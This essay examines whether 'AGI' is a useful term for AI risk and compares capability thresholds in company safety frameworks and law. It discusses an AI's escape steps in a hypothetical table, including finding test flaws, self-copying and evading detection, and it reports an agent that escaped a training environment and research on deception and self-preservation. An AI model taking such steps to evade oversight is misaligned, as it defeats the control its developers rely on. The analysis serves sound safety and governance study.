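### The argument on LessWrong

On LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk discuss it, some members want to keep "AGI" because they think it refers to a real kind of mind. They compare current AI to an approximation in mathematics. The sine function, for example, equals an infinite series:

sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …

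The first two terms of the Taylor series for sin x, x − x³/6, are a good approximation when x is small. At x = 0.5 they give 0.4792, and the true value is 0.4794. At x = 5 they give about −15.8, while the true value is about −0.96. On this view, a language model can similarly match general intelligence on problems like those in its training data and still fail badly on very different ones, where a true AGI would keep working.

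Defenders of the term think the category allows a useful shortcut. If every AGI could automate the economy, and researchers could show that a certain system was an AGI, they would know without checking each job that it could automate the economy. The defenders accept that finding a system is *not* an AGI proves much less. According to *Why do you define “AGI” through its internals*, language models could become able to kill everyone without being AGI, and a large enough antimatter bomb isn't AGI either.

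Others define AGI by its role in history, as the point after which civilisation could go on developing without people. This resembles Cotra's milestone and also shows why AGI matters, but it gives testers very little to look for in advance.

Critics reply that the word adds nothing once someone asks a specific question. Whether current methods can automate AI research with the computing power available, for example, doesn't depend on what people call the result. *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, a post recommending Toner's essay, argues that disputes over whether language models are AGI show how little the term now helps. Defenders answer that people need short names, because nobody will write out a full definition in every comment.

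Members of the forum spent years reading that AGI could kill everyone, and those arguments were usually about systems far more capable than a chatbot. In February 2026, a post called *AGI is Here* announced that two new models qualified as AGI. It used criteria its author might have given in 2018, which were reasoning about new problems, planning, achieving goals and being able to attempt most tasks. A reader who combines the old warnings with this announcement may conclude that the warnings were wrong because no catastrophe has followed, even though the two concern different systems. Applying the term to less capable systems can therefore discredit the arguments that made it important.

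Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will gain the important abilities together. A single term is a good warning if general intelligence is one thing, because AI that acquires it will gain many abilities at around the same time. If general intelligence is a loose collection of abilities, AI will gain them separately and people should track each one. Progress so far has been uneven across abilities, which favours the second view but doesn't rule out a missing component that would connect the rest.

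*Sapience, understanding, and "AGI"* argues that some abilities missing from current AI, including actively learning new facts and concepts, are closely related, so gaining them could cause a jump in capability. A follow-up post, *What's a better term now that AGI is too vague*, argues that an AI that keeps learning may come to interpret its goals differently as its beliefs change, so tests of its behaviour at release may not apply a year later. This is a serious safety concern, and "AI that keeps learning after release" expresses it more clearly than "AGI".

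### Dangerous combinations

If people replace "AGI" with a list of separate abilities, they may overlook what an AI could do by combining them. In a hypothetical case, an AI must succeed at four steps to escape from a company's computers. The company tests each step separately and raises the alarm if the AI succeeds at any of them more than 80% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a flaw in its testing environment | 70% | 95% |
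| Copies itself to an outside computer | 70% | 10% |
| Gets money for more computing power | 70% | 10% |
| Avoids detection | 70% | 10% |
| Does the company raise the alarm? | No | Yes |
| Chance of completing all four steps | 24% | 0.1% |

If success at one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of escape is the product of the four percentages. Model A is about 250 times as likely to escape as Model B, but only Model B sets off the alarm. If Model A's predecessor managed each step 50% of the time, its chance of escape was about 6%, so small improvements at each step have almost quadrupled the risk without setting off the alarm.

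*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that thresholds for individual capabilities don't usually account for capabilities that compound. The report also found no consensus on which abilities an AI would need to escape human control, what smaller skills make up those abilities, or how strong each must be.

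The evidence about single abilities is patchy too. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the overall evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that it pointed towards the risk but had serious limitations, not that the risk was small. No study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The only two studies of autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself and keep running, had conflicting results. Uuk and colleagues covered only models available up to mid-2025. They assessed each property separately and say they didn't model how the properties might work together.

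The company in the example could test the whole escape instead of the four steps. That requires no view about AGI, but it covers only the routes that the testers have thought of. An AI that couldn't find a flaw in the software might persuade an employee to let it out, or get help from another AI. A list of abilities can't cover every such substitution, while the term "AGI" at least reminds people that one system may be able to do many things and choose among them. This is probably the best reason for risk researchers to keep the term, or at least some word for a system with that range of abilities.

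But it is only a reminder. Model A fails at each step 30% of the time, and many people would deny that it was AGI. Anyone waiting for the term to apply would miss it, as the company did.

Another worry is that dropping the term could distract people from what companies are trying to build. After company leaders began to play the term down in 2025, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that people shouldn't forget that some companies are explicitly trying to build systems "smarter than any human". "Whatever you call this, it's dangerous," he said. Tegmark suspected the companies of wanting people to forget. Even if they had no such motive, a debate about terminology can take up time people would have spent discussing the companies' aim. But Adler's description is clearer than "AGI" and just as alarming, so dropping the term needn't distract people if they describe that aim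 as plainly as he did.

### Dangers that arrive before AGI

The term can also make people complacent, because those who believe that AI becomes dangerous only when it reaches AGI may be reassured to hear "this isn't AGI." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any definition. People could also make the opposite mistake and assume that a system is dangerous because it is AGI. A system could do enough valuable work to meet an economic definition of AGI but never pursue goals by itself, and so lack the planning that Carlsmith's argument requires.

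AI systems with uneven abilities are the most likely to be dangerous early. An AI that was superb at hacking and good at deceiving people but unable to learn a new job would fail almost every definition of AGI in use. The OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, before OpenAI's leaders said the AGI era had begun. Its escape is the kind of early warning Carlsmith had in mind, although the agent wasn't trying to take over the world.

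People who write about loss of control disagree about how capable an AI would have to be to cause it. Stix and colleagues found definitions that seem to require AI more intelligent than humans, others that refer to superintelligence, and one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes advanced AI, "such as AGI", operating outside human control. The phrase "such as" allows for weaker systems, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that loss of control requires AGI.

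How capable an AI must be to cause harm also depends on how bad the harm is. Stix and colleagues plotted 12 concrete scenarios from the literature. Eight involved great damage that people could eventually contain, perhaps only with enormous effort. The other four were at the most extreme level, with permanent harm and possibly human extinction. An AI would probably need far less ability to disable hospitals and ports for a month than to permanently defeat humanity. People who worry only about AGI may therefore neglect most of the scenarios that researchers have described in detail.

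Since nobody knows which combinations of abilities are dangerous, Stix and colleagues recommend restricting what an AI can reach and what it may do. In the invented example, keeping Model A away from money and outside computers would make two of its four steps much harder, whatever its test scores. They expect such limits to weaken over time, as businesses find reasons to give AI more access and AI becomes better at persuading people to grant it. But a company can decide today whether an AI should have a bank account without knowing whether it is AGI.

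## Capability thresholds in company safety policies and law

Most rules for advanced AI already work without the term "AGI". Companies have written policies, called safety frameworks, that list specific dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Laws often apply based on how much computing power was used to train a model. The best-known promise that depends on the term is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, and it is unclear whether that promise still applies.

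### OpenAI's promise to a rival

OpenAI promised to help a safety-minded rival that was close to AGI instead of competing with it, because OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presented the promise and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

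OpenAI's promise to step aside for a safer rival remained unchanged in its charter, which the company hadn't withdrawn and still had on its website in June 2026. Euronews (2026) had reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because the company's new principles left the promise out.

If the promise still stands, whether it applies now depends on the definition of AGI. Greg Brockman believes OpenAI has already reached AGI, in which case no rival can reach it first and the promise has lapsed. Under Demis Hassabis's stricter definition, no one has reached AGI yet, and a rival such as Anthropic might be close enough to trigger the promise. The charter doesn't name anyone to judge how close a rival is, or whether that rival takes safety seriously enough.

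### Automated research and biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. It covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines either of the following:

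- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research.

The second condition is met only if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

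Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally uses three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a company progressing at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

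The policy also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of the few hundred leading specialists to develop a new weapon could use the model instead. Anthropic has in mind harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

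OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar categories but set the thresholds at different points. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Progress at double the rate, plausibly because of automation | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates |
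| Automated AI research | Replaces all research scientists and engineers | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Replaces any Google team working on AI algorithms, at similar cost |
| Lower threshold for biological or chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Meaningful help for novices making known weapons | Help for people with low to moderate resources that adds severe expected harm |
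| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

None of these definitions requires a model to be generally intelligent. A model could reach the biological threshold and still be unable to do an unrelated task such as booking a flight. The term "AGI" did appear in an earlier version of Google DeepMind's process, where the bodies that could approve the company's plans included an "AGI Safety Council".

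In all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has reached a threshold. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, see the decision afterwards. They have to approve it in advance only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk posed by other developers' models.

The consequences of reaching a threshold vary by company and level. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at its "High" level. At "Critical", it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that reaches one of its thresholds. For advanced research abilities, it also requires a safety case before large-scale internal use.

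Under its plan for automated research, Anthropic would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. It would also pursue ambitious security projects, test its models for bad behaviour and publish risk reports for outside review. The plan doesn't include a halt. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as "not hard commitments".

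It also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as security that could resist the most capable attackers, but doesn't commit to following them alone because, it argues, if careful companies pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also take competitors' actions into account. The charter was based on the opposite assumption, that a company could make a race less dangerous by dropping out of it.

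Anthropic used to promise more, describing its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also once set its research threshold at automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which a model could do long before it could replace the whole research staff. When the company adopted the new approach in February 2026, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments".

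### Anthropic declares a threshold met

Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold in a document for investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three versions of the relevant paragraph:

- **26 October.** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November.** It admitted that this had already happened in the past, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
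- **10 November.** It said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The last version also dropped a sentence saying Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

A day before the declaration, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the pace of progress across models, including ones that don't exist yet, can meet the threshold.

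It makes sense to count expected progress because benchmark scores reflect how fast research was going when a company built the model, so a company that waits for several generations of scores may act a year late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see what it is based on. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the forecasts while assessing research speed, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing them.

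### METR's criticism of the earlier reports

METR had already criticised Anthropic's previous two risk reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used.

METR complained that the public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, although METR had calculated 1.97 from the private figures. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The public statement was therefore accurate, but it didn't show how close the company was to its threshold.

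METR criticised Anthropic but did not accuse it of ignoring the threshold. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It thought the models might have crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. A threshold of exactly two makes clear what to measure, but when the estimate is this close, the measurement can't show whether a company has crossed the threshold, so the company has to decide using its own judgement.

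A company can set a clear capability threshold and still run out of tests difficult enough to show that a model is below it. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices in an open-ended research task.

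*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. Anthropic's policy is stricter for models past the research threshold. If a report on such a model leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, an outside reviewer must see the private version and be free to criticise it publicly, without revealing secrets. But Anthropic's leaders, board or trust decide whether the report leaves out such information.

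### What happened after the threshold

Some of the planned work was already under way when Anthropic declared the threshold met. The company had aimed to build a method that would find ways around its biological-weapons filters better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this work on 6 October, almost three months early.

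On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its plan for the research threshold doesn't call for such a pause, but a separate commitment might require a delay. Anthropic must delay development and deployment if it has or will soon have a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay must last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The declaration brings Anthropic closer to meeting the conditions for a delay, but clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find because OpenAI is so close behind or ahead.

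OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, rather than after an announcement that a model had reached "Critical". The two most drastic steps of the autumn therefore show that companies can stop, but they are little evidence that companies stop when a model reaches a threshold.

Thresholds have had more effect on ordinary safeguards. In 2025 both companies introduced stronger protections against biological misuse before they were sure that their models had reached the relevant threshold. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August risk report. The rule did not prevent the lapse, but because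 it was specific, the lapse was easy to recognise.

### Computing power and the law

Lawmakers have mostly avoided measuring models' abilities. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a hundred times the Commission's guide figure for counting a model as general-purpose. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

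California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law lets companies set their own capability thresholds, so Anthropic's "double the rate" threshold can matter legally even though it isn't in any statute.

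Computing power is much easier to check than intelligence, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to danger. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years by an equally capable one trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the European line. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools or more computation when it answers. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities, and it would then also cover a larger number of harmless models.

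### Dangers that aren't on the list

A framework covers only the dangers the company chose to include. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for hacking, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set a threshold for it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own five months later. Separate thresholds can also miss abilities that are dangerous only in combination.

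Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with what people want, partly addresses this by combining several abilities with the access people have given the system. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of acting independently and deceiving people. But it is vaguer than the other thresholds, because people can disagree about what counts as "moderate" or "highly relied on".

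The thresholds keep changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new versions of the thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons, both adopted since the previous report. Some changes are improvements, such as Anthropic's clarification of its research threshold in April after readers found the wording unclear. Nobody could clarify "AGI" for everyone in this way. However, a company can also raise a threshold as its models get close to it.

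Anthropic has also recognised that rules about individual models may not be enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is working on a policy about the speed of research. Dario Amodei has since proposed a mandatory pause of 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a new frontier model, according to RBC's *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026). A fixed pause would give testers time to look for dangers nobody had listed, though regulators would still need to define "frontier".

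### Limits on superintelligence

Some proposals would limit AI's overall capability, and these are hard to express without a general term. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak.

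A general term suits this purpose. People who fear unemployment, extinction or the loss of political freedom can all sign the same sentence, whereas they would be likely to argue over each item in a list of thresholds. But a regulator couldn't enforce the ban as written, because it would have to know before a training run whether the result would be superintelligent. A jagged system could also become very dangerous while still failing at a few cognitive tasks. To turn the statement into law, legislators would need something like the computing thresholds or a list of forbidden abilities. The US government's use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI makes a clear definition even more necessary.

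Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that on 30 November OpenAI's Altman and Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

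They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If it always gives the right piece a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. At 50%, the perplexity is 2. A lower score is better.

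Perplexity is more exact than any definition of superintelligence, and companies can calculate it with little compute. They would have to use the same text, split it into tokens the same way, and keep it out of training. Relating the score to human ability is harder. Language models became better than people at predicting the next word years ago, when they were still bad at most jobs, so human performance on this test is a poor guide to when a model becomes dangerous. Two models with the same perplexity could also differ greatly in their ability to hack or deceive, because of later training or better tools.

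Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so they seem to want more than a perplexity score. Monitoring is more directly related to the danger, and it could be tested by having a model try to hide forbidden actions from its monitors. But they haven't said where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.
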